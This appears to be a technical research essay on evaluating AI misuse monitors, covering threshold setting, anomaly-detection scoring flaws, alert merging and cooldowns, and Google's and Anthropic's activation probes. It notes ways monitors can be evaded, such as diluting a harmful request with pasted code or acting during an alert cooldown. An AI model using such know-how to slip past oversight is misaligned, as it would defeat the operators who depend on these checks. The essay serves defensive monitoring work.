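The method can make a monitor's threshold too strict or too lenient. A single unflagged token ends a cluster, so scores that repeatedly cross the cutoff make the estimated index too high and the threshold stricter than necessary. With Gaussian scores, the threshold comes out too lenient because peaks cluster less at the final threshold than at the lower cutoff where the method estimates the index.

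The theory also requires a stable distribution and dependence between scores that fades as they get further apart. Each conversation has its own baseline, so a long record of one can't show how often others will cross the threshold. A developer with enough benign sessions can avoid these problems by setting the threshold directly from each session's maximum score.

### One event, several possible scores

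A threshold determines which steps a detector flags, but not how many successes and mistakes those flags count as. Suppose a ten-step session contains one harmful event spanning steps 2 to 6 and another at step 9, and the detector flags steps 5 and 8. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines precision with recall.

Scoring by point treats every step separately. Scoring by segment counts each harmful event once and each unbroken run of flags once. Point adjustment marks a whole event as flagged if the monitor flagged any step of it, then scores by point.

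| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By point | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| By segment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| With point adjustment | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

The monitor found one of the two events and raised one false alarm, as the middle row describes. Researchers adopted point adjustment because one alert during an incident is often enough for an operator to act. But the method mixes units, because it counts one lucky flag as detecting every step of a long event and a false flag as only a single step.

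Point adjustment greatly raises the score of a detector that flags steps at random. Suppose each anomaly lasts 500 steps, anomalies make up 5% of the data, and the detector flags 1% of steps. It has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one step of any given anomaly. Its F1 is 0.91 with point adjustment and 0.02 without.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five standard datasets. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the best F1.

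| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best of seven, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best of seven, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.81 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

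With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the datasets. The exception is SMD, where anomalies average only 90 steps, so random flags have fewer chances to land inside one. Without adjustment, random scores do about as well as flagging every step. On MSL, for example, 10.5% of steps are anomalous, so flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.19, and the best published detector reaches only 0.217.

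Kim and colleagues also tried using the size of the raw sensor readings as the anomaly score, with no model. Without point adjustment, this score beat most of the seven detectors on four of the five datasets.

### Limits on the credit for one hit

Kim and colleagues propose giving credit for a whole segment only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. At a limit of 50%, the ten-step monitor would get no adjustment, because it flagged only one of the five harmful steps, and its F1 would return to 0.25. To avoid depending on one limit, they average F1 over all percentages from 0 to 100. On SWaT, a trained model got 0.88 by this measure, and random anomaly scores got 0.41.

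*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes two other changes, which are to count each event once however long it lasts, as in scoring by segment, and to give credit only for an alarm within the first $k$ steps of an event. With a limit of three steps, the flag at step 5 comes too late and the monitor has missed both events. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) notes that random guessing scores much lower under a delay limit. When any warning during the event is enough, the paper recommends a composite score that combines recall by segment with precision by point.

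Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, let the user decide how much each aspect of a detection is worth. For a single real event $R$, their recall is

$$\alpha \times \text{existence} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{cardinality} \times \text{overlap}$$

Existence is 1 if the detector flags any part of the event. Overlap is the share of the event that it flags, optionally with more weight on early or late steps. The cardinality factor is usually $1/x$ when $x$ separate runs of flags touch the event, so it penalizes fragmented detection. The final recall is the average over events, so a long event counts no more than a short one. Precision is computed the same way for each run of flags, but without the existence term.

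In the ten-step example, with $\alpha = 0$ and equal weights, recall is 0.20 for the first event and 0 for the second, an average of 0.10. With all the weight on existence, recall is 0.50. Weighting early steps more heavily lowers the first event's recall from 0.20 to 0.13, because the flag came late. Precision normally ignores timing. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), an alarm on the first step of a four-step anomaly and an alarm on the last step both have a range-based precision of 1.

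Two people can therefore rank the same detectors differently by choosing different weights. For a monitor that can interrupt a session, detecting an event at all and detecting it early matter most, and flagging the event's remaining steps adds little.

### The Numenta benchmark

Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, designed their scoring to reward early detection. Their Numenta Anomaly Benchmark has 58 data files from sources such as servers, industrial machines and social media. Each labelled anomaly sits at the centre of a window. The windows in each file are equal in length and together cover 10% of the file.

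Only the first alarm in a window affects the score. Its reward falls along an S-shaped curve, from almost 1 for an early alarm to 0 at the end of the window. A detector loses slightly fewer points for an alarm just after the window than for one far from any anomaly. It also loses points for missing a window.

In one worked example, a detector raises one false alarm before a window, two alarms inside it, one false alarm shortly after it and another much later. The first alarm inside the window scores 0.9999, and the second adds nothing. The three false alarms score -1, -0.8093 and -1, and the standard settings multiply each of these by 0.11, which gives a total of 0.6909. Each false alarm therefore subtracts at most about a ninth of what the detection adds.

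The Numenta score gives early alarms little extra credit. If position runs from -1 at the start of the window to 0 at its end, the scoring curve still gives 0.85 to an alarm halfway through. Tatbul and colleagues compared artificial detections that overlapped the front of each anomaly with others that overlapped the back. The Numenta score was 0.67 for the front detections and 0.63 for the back ones, while their own F1, with more weight on early steps, was 0.42 and 0.11.

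Lavin and Ahmad chose the standard weights so that a detector raising alarms at random 10% of the time would score zero on average. Their random detector still scored 16.8 out of 100, because the benchmark sets each detector's threshold to maximize its score on the full dataset. The best detector, Numenta's own, scored 64.7. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also found that random predictions can get fairly high scores under both this benchmark and point adjustment.

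The windows also lead to inconsistent scoring of clustered alarms. When one server's CPU usage rose and stayed high, a detector from Twitter kept raising alarms for several days. Alarms after the first carried no penalty if they fell inside the window, but each one outside it counted as a separate false alarm, even though they all had the same cause.

### Flawed data and a newer test

Even a sound scoring rule can't make up for a poor dataset. Wu and Keogh showed in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2021) that a single line of code could find the anomalies in 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in a popular Yahoo benchmark. For 193 of them, it was enough to flag any step where the value changed by more than a fixed amount. Wu and Keogh chose the constants separately for each series, knowing where the anomalies were, so the one-liners are not usable detectors, but they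 show how easy the series are.

Wu and Keogh found other faults. In some NASA series, one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Many Yahoo anomalies come near the end of the series, so a rule that always flags the last point does well. Numenta's record of New York taxi rides has five labelled anomalies, but they found at least seven more events that deserved a label, including Independence Day and a large protest march. If a detector flagged those seven events, they would be counted as false alarms.

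They recommend abandoning the Yahoo, Numenta and NASA datasets and the server data in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series. Liu and Paparrizos's *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) presented a larger benchmark of 1,020 series selected from about 4,000.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether newer metrics can tell real detectors from random ones. The main test used the 250 series of the UCR archive and six established detectors, including isolation forests and nearest-neighbour distance. Lyu counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score, first with a single run and then with the best of several.

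| Metric | One random run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credit for alarms near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC, by point | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve, by point | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Point adjustment, at least 50% of the segment flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |

Real detectors clearly beat a random detector when each is scored on a single run. That advantage can disappear if someone runs the random detector with many seeds and reports its best score, unless the metric is based on precision and recall. On those metrics, a random detector's score stays near the share of anomalous steps, which has a median of 0.34% in this archive.

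Lyu attributes the wide scatter in AUC to each series having only one anomalous segment. Persistence in the random scores from one step to the next must matter too. For independent random scores and an anomaly of 101 steps, the archive's median anomaly length, AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around 0.5, so the best of 41 runs would stay below 0.6 in most series. But ten of Lyu's 41 attempts were random walks, which move little in 101 steps compared with their range over the whole series. A walk therefore gives the entire anomaly similar scores, which may be high or low by chance. The best of ten such walks typically has an AUC of around 0.9.

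A random baseline for a safety monitor should therefore produce scores that are as correlated over time as the monitor's own. A baseline of independent noise would make chance performance look much less variable than it is.

### Merging alarms and cooldown periods

In live use, operators usually handle clustered alarms with one of two rules. Merging combines alarms into a single incident if the gap between them is shorter than some limit. A cooldown suppresses further alarms for a fixed time after the first. Both rules reduce the number of notifications but not the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm, because the first alarm is still reported. In the earlier example with clusters of 20, merging would reduce about 10,000 flags in 10,000 sessions to about 500 incidents, but 490 sessions would still have a false alarm.

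The gaps between flags can guide the choice of merging limit. In that example, where gaps between clusters average about 20,000 tokens, a limit of 100 tokens would join nearly all flags with the same cause and join two unrelated clusters only about 0.5% of the time.

That estimate applies to false alarms that occur independently. A second harmful event often comes soon after the first, because the first led to it or the same user was behind both. Suppose an agent reads security documentation and sets off false alarms at steps 100, 130, 160 and 190. At step 210 it starts to upload a password file, and the monitor flags steps 210 and 220.

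| Rule | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Merge flags less than 50 steps apart | One incident, starting at step 100 |
| Cooldown of 100 steps | Alarms at steps 100 and 210 |
| Cooldown of 150 steps | One alarm, at step 100 |

If flags are merged, an operator who looks at step 100, sees documentation and closes the incident will miss the upload. Merging also has no natural end, because each new flag extends the incident, so a steady trickle of harmless flags can keep one open for a whole session. A cooldown does end, but an event that starts and finishes within it produces no alarm. An attacker who knows the rule could deliberately trigger a harmless alarm and act during the cooldown.

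Common scores can miss this failure. On temperature data from an industrial machine, Tatbul and colleagues' detector reported two separate anomalies as one range but still had a recall of 1.0, because it had flagged every time step of both. The usual cardinality factor penalizes joining them by lowering precision. The UCR archive can't reveal the problem either, because none of its test series has more than one anomaly.

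Operators can keep most of the benefit of both rules by recording every flag and suppressing only repeat notifications. They can send a new notification if the score rises well above its earlier peak or if the flag concerns a different kind of harm. Testing such a rule requires running it on sessions with two distinct events close together and counting how many of the second events reach the operator.

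## Google's misuse probes for Gemini, trained on short prompts and run on long ones

Merging and cooldown rules act on flags a monitor has already raised, whereas the aggregation rule determines whether a long session produces a flag at all. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several aggregation rules on the same task, using probes trained on short prompts and run on prompts of nearly a million tokens. The mean probe missed almost every long attack, while one maximum-based probe flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

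The probes had to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in the text users send to Gemini. Each probe classified a prompt once, as a whole. The study's false-positive rates are therefore the share of benign prompts flagged, and the results don't show how early in a prompt a probe could have flagged it. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini.

### The data and the threshold

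The appendix lists these data sets:

| Data set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign prompts | 1,206 | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Short attacks (under 10,000 tokens) | 1,928 | 483 | 918 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 41 | 80 | 320 |
| Long benign prompts (over 900,000 tokens on average) | 0 | 202 | 812 |
| Long attacks | 0 | 429 | 1,718 |
| Short attacks with a known jailbreak applied | 0 | 4,277 | 17,108 |
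| Short attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 0 | 103 | 431 |

The team built the long benign prompts from short coding requests. They used Gemini to recall several GitHub repositories related to each request, then added that code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the maximum length. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Two other sets contain "hard negatives", which are benign security questions that look like attacks. One set contains single prompts, and the other contains synthetic conversations that seem to be heading towards an attack but never become malicious.

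Some results are based on fewer cases than one would expect from the table. To prevent leakage, the team excluded the 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks that reused requests from the short training data, which left 436. For the probes trained only on short data, every published miss rate on long attacks corresponds to a whole number of misses out of 231, so the test set probably had 231 prompts. If each request appeared in all three positions, those prompts contain only 77 separate requests. The rates for benign multi-turn security conversations fit a set of 61 conversations.

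Each probe had one threshold for all the test sets. The team chose the threshold that minimized weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary benign prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for hard negatives. In the main experiments, the team used long prompts only for evaluation, so it set the thresholds on shorter ones. The short benign prompts in the test set were all coding requests, and the validation set had none of these, so even the short test prompts included a kind of benign request that the team had not used to set the thresholds.

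### Five ways to score a prompt

The two simplest probes start from the usual weighted sum of a token's activations, $z_t = w^\top h_t + b$. The others first pass $h_t$ through a small two-layer network to get a vector $y_t$. Each head in these probes then uses two learned vectors to compute an attention score $a_t = q^\top y_t$, which sets how much the token counts, and a value $u_t = v^\top y_t$, which measures how harmful the token looks. The rules for a prompt of $n$ tokens are below. The last three are written for a single head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results.

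| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$ |
| Exponential moving average | $\max_t m_t$, where $m_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,m_{t-1}$ |
| Attention | $\frac{\sum_t e^{a_t}u_t}{\sum_t e^{a_t}}$ |
| MultiMax | $\max_t u_t$ |
| Rolling-window attention | $\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}u_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}$ |

In the second row, $\gamma$ is the weight of the newest token. The Google team credits this kind of probe to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. That paper studied ways to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) with little compute. The probe in the last row computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

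The table below gives the results on long prompts and the benign sets to compare them with.

| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Benign security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 87.88% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 0.4% |
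| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.84% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 3.03% |
| Architecture found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 6.56% | 4.76% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 1.34% |

### Averages dilute a short harmful passage

The mean probe missed only 13.69% of the short attacks but 229 of the 231 long ones. It averages scores across the whole prompt, so the same harmful request raises the mean less in a longer prompt. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points above the benign text around it. It raises the mean by 1 point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 points in a prompt of 900,000.

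Averaging over a longer prompt also reduces noise, but not enough to make up for the weaker signal. The harmful passage's contribution shrinks as $1/n$, while the noise shrinks at best as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight than benign ones, but a fixed number of harmful tokens gets a smaller share of the total weight as the prompt grows. If 100 harmful tokens have attention scores 5 points above the rest, each counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as a benign token. Together they receive 94% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.6% in one of 900,000. The same probe can therefore work well on short prompts and miss 88% of the long attacks.

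The weighted error the team used to rank probes partly hides this failure. The attention probe's overall test error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for rolling-window attention. Missing 88% of the long attacks accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points of the 3.53%, because missed attacks have a low weight and long attacks make up only one of the five attack sets. Anyone choosing a probe by weighted error alone could pick one that an attacker can defeat by pasting in a few code repositories.

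### Maximums give every token a chance

The maximum rule has the opposite weakness. A harmful passage keeps its full score however much text surrounds it, so the 20-head MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks. But every benign token is another chance for the score to cross the threshold, as in the 1,000-token example at the start. The probe flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.12% of short ones.

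Extra heads make this worse. If a head's values were independent and normally distributed, its highest value in 900,000 tokens would be about 1.6 standard deviations above its highest in 1,000. The probe adds up each head's maximum, so with 20 heads the total rises 20 times as much. If the heads are independent, the random spread of the total grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. Twenty mildly unusual tokens in unrelated files can then together trigger an alarm. The ordinary MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of the long benign prompts, about a tenth as many.

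The moving-average probe smooths its scores before taking the maximum, but it still flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts. It also flagged 46 of the 61 benign security conversations (75.41%). If those conversations are independent, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 63% to 84%. The probe caught 94.59% of the multi-turn attacks, so it flagged most conversations about security, harmful or not. Rolling-window attention caught 73.75% of the same attacks and flagged 11.48% of the benign security conversations.

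A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. The team repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours fewer false alarms. The 20-head MultiMax probe then flagged 0.14% of short benign prompts and 23.40% of long ones, a ratio of 167, up from 73. The mean probe missed every long attack.

### Three repairs

Rolling-window attention combines the two rules. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of a single odd token, and because the window has a fixed length, distant text can't dilute a harmful passage. The probe still takes the maximum over the windows, so longer prompts give more chances of a false alarm. In the test, the false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% on short benign prompts to 1.23% on long ones.

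The team trained 20-head probes with the rolling-window rule, then tested them with either that rule or MultiMax. With windows, the probes wrongly flagged 1.0% of long benign prompts and missed 5.19% of long attacks, compared with 6.53% and 0% with MultiMax. This comparison isolates the benefit of the windows fairly well because the test prompts were the same, although the team chose the best training run and the threshold separately for each rule.

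The second repair came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final one takes the highest and lowest values of several features across the prompt, and it missed 4.76% of the long attacks. The team emphasizes that this probe learned its weights only from short prompts, but long prompts still influenced its architecture, because the search used some of them to decide which designs to keep.

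Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts. This is possible because training can widen the gap in attention scores. With a gap of 12 points instead of 5, the 100 harmful tokens in the example would get 95% of the weight even in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. But the activations for the long prompts didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out raised the cost of training to 22 times that of short-prompt training.

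The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and resampled these runs to compare designs. Rolling-window attention beat the mean, moving-average, attention and MultiMax baselines in more than 99% of the resamples, but the differences among the best designs were not significant. This procedure accounts for variation from the random starting points but not from the choice of test prompts. Rolling-window attention missed 7 of 231 long attacks and the searched architecture missed 11, and a new set of prompts could easily reverse that order. Neither repair solved the other shifts. Rolling-window attention still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of those rewritten as stories.

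In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that maximum-type rules cause false alarms because a few technical terms can get a benign biology question flagged. They train their probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long, and penalize uneven scores in benign text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes. The averaging may contribute less to this gain than it seems to, because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 of them, so one extreme token can raise all eight scores. The exchanges about biological, chemical and similar weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the million-token case remains untested.

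### Length, content and construction change together

The jump from 1.12% to 82.14% may reflect the content of the long prompts as well as the effect of running a probe on a long correlated stream. The long prompts consist mostly of source code that Gemini recalled, and few real users write prompts this way. The comparison is still partly controlled, because the requests inside the long benign prompts come from the short benign test set. The code around those requests is new, and the probes had seen little or nothing like it in training.

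By a rough calculation, length alone doesn't predict well how often the probes flag long benign prompts. If the short benign prompts are under 10,000 tokens, as the short attacks are, a long prompt holds at least 90 times as much text. With 90 independent chances of a false alarm at 1.01% each, the moving-average probe would flag 60% of long benign prompts, but it flagged 13.55%. The shortfall would be explained if false alarms cluster in the same prompts, or if repository code scores lower than ordinary coding requests. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, the same calculation gives at least 64%, which is compatible with the observed 82%.

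Comparing the two probes also shows that length doesn't fully explain their flag rates. The moving-average probe flagged far more of the security conversations than of the million-token coding prompts, while the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 9.84% of the security conversations and 82.14% of the coding prompts. If only length mattered, both would have done worst on the longest prompts, so content also matters, and each probe reacts to different content.

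These results also don't isolate the effect of autocorrelation. The mean, attention and MultiMax rules give a prompt the same score regardless of the order of its token scores, so that order can't explain why those three probes failed. Dependence between token scores can still affect how the high ones are distributed among prompts. To measure this, the team could pool the token scores from all the long benign prompts, reassign them at random to prompts of the same lengths and recount the false alarms. The overall distribution of scores would stay the same, so any change in the false-alarm rate would come from dependence. To measure the effect of length, they could cut the same benign prompts to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

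Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, ran a controlled test of this kind on text classifiers. They placed a short unsafe passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The average share of unsafe texts caught by 15 safety classifiers fell from 76.04% to 25.10%, a drop of about 51 percentage points. When they instead filled the added length with copies of the unsafe passage, the share fell by about 18 points, from 85.41% to 67.50%. Detection therefore worsened with length even without dilution, but it worsened much more when the added text was harmless.

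Repeating a passage also increases the amount of harmful text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the proportion. In another experiment, on six of the classifiers, hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%, while keeping only an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. The surrounding text therefore makes unsafe material harder to detect even when the amount of that material stays fixed.

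These classifiers are language models that read the whole text without explicitly averaging token scores, so dilution is not limited to the mean probe. In Google's own test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given a prompt describing the task, missed 55.41% of the long attacks. Chen and colleagues found almost no change in the average share of safe texts judged safe, so their results support the dilution account but have little bearing on the maximum effect.

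### A few examples from the traffic itself

The ranking of the aggregation rules can reverse on short texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those seeking medical advice. None of their texts was longer than 4,000 tokens. Mean, attention and softmax probes (which weight each token by its own score) did best, while taking the maximum over tokens or over 40-token rolling means did worse. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a cyberattack request can be contained in one sentence. To choose an aggregation rule, a developer therefore needs to know how long the traffic is and how much of the text the label depends on.

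McKenzie and colleagues also measured how much a probe improves when trained on examples of the traffic it will run on. They first trained the probe on about 8,000 synthetic texts written by GPT-4o. They then trained it for 20 more passes on a small sample from each of four other data sets, half of it high-stakes and half low-stakes, and repeated the procedure five times. With 32 of these examples, mean AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it passed 0.97, higher than the best prompted language model in their comparison.

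Going from 0.91 to 0.94 means that the probe misranks a third fewer pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. The probe improved this much with only 32 more examples after 8,000 synthetic ones, which suggests the main problem was a mismatch between distributions. If the problem had been a shortage of independent examples, so few new ones would not have helped so much. Google's results on public data sets also support this explanation, because ordinary attention probes were among the best when training and test data came from the same distribution.

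A developer also needs a usable threshold, which better ranking does not provide. Before the extra training, the best of these probes caught only 43% of high-stakes texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its probabilities were consistently too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. A balanced sample of 32 contains 16 benign examples, far fewer than the 59 independent benign sessions needed to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%. The 16 harmful examples may be harder to get. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a developer sampling at random would have to read about 160,000 sessions to find 16. Choosing candidates with an existing monitor would be much faster, but the sample would leave out the attacks that monitor misses.

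## Anthropic's streaming probes and the averaging of neighbouring tokens

Google's misuse probes score a finished prompt once, while Anthropic's run as the model writes its reply and can stop it partway. Anthropic's probes therefore have to score incomplete text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe uses the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and gives a new score at each token, but its training data has only one label for each exchange between a user and the model.

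### One label for a whole exchange

The simplest way to train such a probe is to copy the exchange's label to every token and minimize cross-entropy at each one. But harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges open with the same question about fertilizer, and only one of them goes on to discuss explosives. The activations for the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give both the same probability of harm, $p$. One exchange has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless", so the combined loss at each token of the opening is

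$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the probe learns to give harmless text a 50% probability of harm.

More generally, the best $p$ is the share of training exchanges with that opening that turn out to be harmful. This is a sensible forecast of how the exchange will end, but the monitor has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet. The forecast would also be too high in deployment if harmful exchanges are more common in the training data than in real traffic, as they usually are. Labelling shorter passages would avoid the problem, but Cunningham and colleagues kept the exchange labels and changed the loss.

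### The two changes to training

The first change is to average the probe's raw score $z_t$ (its weighted sum, before squashing) over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The second is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the averaged score makes the text look:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

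Here $y$ is the exchange's label, $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1. A very high temperature would weight all positions equally, and a very low one would count only the highest score.

If a harmful exchange of 1,000 tokens has an averaged score of -4 on its harmless first 900 tokens and 4 on its harmful last 100, the opening gets 0.3% of the total weight, compared with 90% under equal weights. In a harmless exchange of the same length that scores -4 throughout, each token has about 300 times the weight of an opening token in the harmful one. If the two exchanges share an opening, the probe therefore learns what to predict there mostly from the harmless one. With the weights held fixed, the probability of harm that minimises the loss on that opening is about 0.3%, compared with 50% under equal weights.

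The same weighting penalizes false alarms. If a benign exchange scores -4 except for 16 positions that score 4, those 16 positions get 98% of the weight. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because in a harmful exchange it would penalize strongly negative scores on a harmless opening.

An earlier Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), dealt with the same problem by training partly on the running maximum, the highest probability the classifier has given so far. This matches how a streaming monitor works, since a decision to stop a reply is final. But each training step then adjusts the classifier through a single token, which can make training unstable, so the team moved gradually from the ordinary loss to one based on the running maximum. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the weighted loss with averaging beat both the running maximum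 and the gradual version.

They also tested each change separately on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers (people who try to get past a model's safeguards) who had not contributed to the training data. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best, with about 1.4% getting through. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones.

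These tests count an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point in the reply, even after harmful text has reached the user, so they don't show whether the flag comes in time. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

### What an average of 16 tokens achieves

Averaging 16 independent scores reduces their standard deviation to a quarter. Correlated scores benefit less. For a first-order autoregressive series, the effective-sample-size formula gives:

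| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Standard deviation of the average, compared with one score | Equivalent number of independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 1.1 |

At an autocorrelation of 0.9, reducing the standard deviation to a quarter would require a window of almost 300 tokens. A window that long would dilute a harmful sentence and delay the alarm.

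A developer who assumed that the scores were independent could set the threshold far too low. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the developer wants 0.1% of benign averages to cross the threshold. Assuming independence, the developer would set it 0.77 standard deviations of a single score above the mean. If the scores had an autocorrelation of 0.9, about 16% of benign averages would cross it.

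Cunningham and colleagues don't report the autocorrelation of their probe's scores, so 0.9 is only an illustration. The autocorrelation depends on what the score measures. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token in 18,705 generated texts, and found that the median lag-1 autocorrelation of that uncertainty was 0.061. Averaging 16 such scores would reduce noise almost as much as averaging 16 independent ones.

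Activations are more persistent. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar activations are at different distances within a text in five open models. The similarity fell slowly with distance and was generally greater in deeper layers. At long distances it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Shuffling the positions within each text left only this constant similarity.

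An autoregressive series has no such constant part, so the table may overstate how much long windows help. If a baseline shared by the whole text makes up 30% of the variance and the rest is independent noise, averaging 16 scores reduces the standard deviation to 59% of its original value, and no window can reduce it below 55%. But a probe's score depends on only one direction in the activations, so it may be more or less persistent than the activations as a whole.

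In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, and that their autocorrelation depends on position. If a probe's scores on benign text also rise with position, averaging neighbouring tokens won't correct that rise.

When the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding average with an exponential moving average, as in one of Google's probes, because it requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try it in training. For independent scores, the two averages reduce noise equally if the newest token has a weight of about 0.12. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, this exponential average reduces the standard deviation to 74% of a single score's, compared with 78% for the sliding average. It also gives 13% of its weight to tokens that the sliding average would have dropped, so a high-scoring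 passage affects the average for longer. Because of these differences, the threshold should be set using exponentially averaged scores.

### Isolated spikes and sustained false signals

Averaging is most useful against isolated spikes. If benign text scores -4 per token and the alarm threshold is 0, a single token that scores 12 raises the average of a 16-token window only from -4 to -3. But if every token of a benign chemistry explanation scores 1, the average is also 1 and the probe raises a false alarm. This happens with any window length that fits inside the explanation. Averaging also delays correct alarms. If harmful text that scores 1 per token follows the benign text, the 16-token average reaches the threshold only at the 13th harmful token.

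Cunningham and colleagues reasonably expect real harm to produce consistently high scores, but an innocent topic can produce them too. Their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate language-model classifiers did, although all of them had thresholds set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

### From WildChat to production traffic

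Setting the threshold by refusal rate avoids the independence error described above. A refusal applies to a whole exchange, so the calibration already reflects how token scores cluster within it. A developer still needs about 3,000 independent exchanges to be 95% confident that the refusal rate is below 0.1%, by the same formula that gave 59 sessions for a 5% limit.

The exchanges used to set a threshold must also resemble real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems, built from language-model classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so both thresholds were stricter than a 0.1% limit required. The most likely explanation is that WildChat differs from Anthropic's traffic, though too small a WildChat sample could also have contributed. Because the two systems' refusal rates fell by different amounts, no single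 correction for WildChat would have fixed both.

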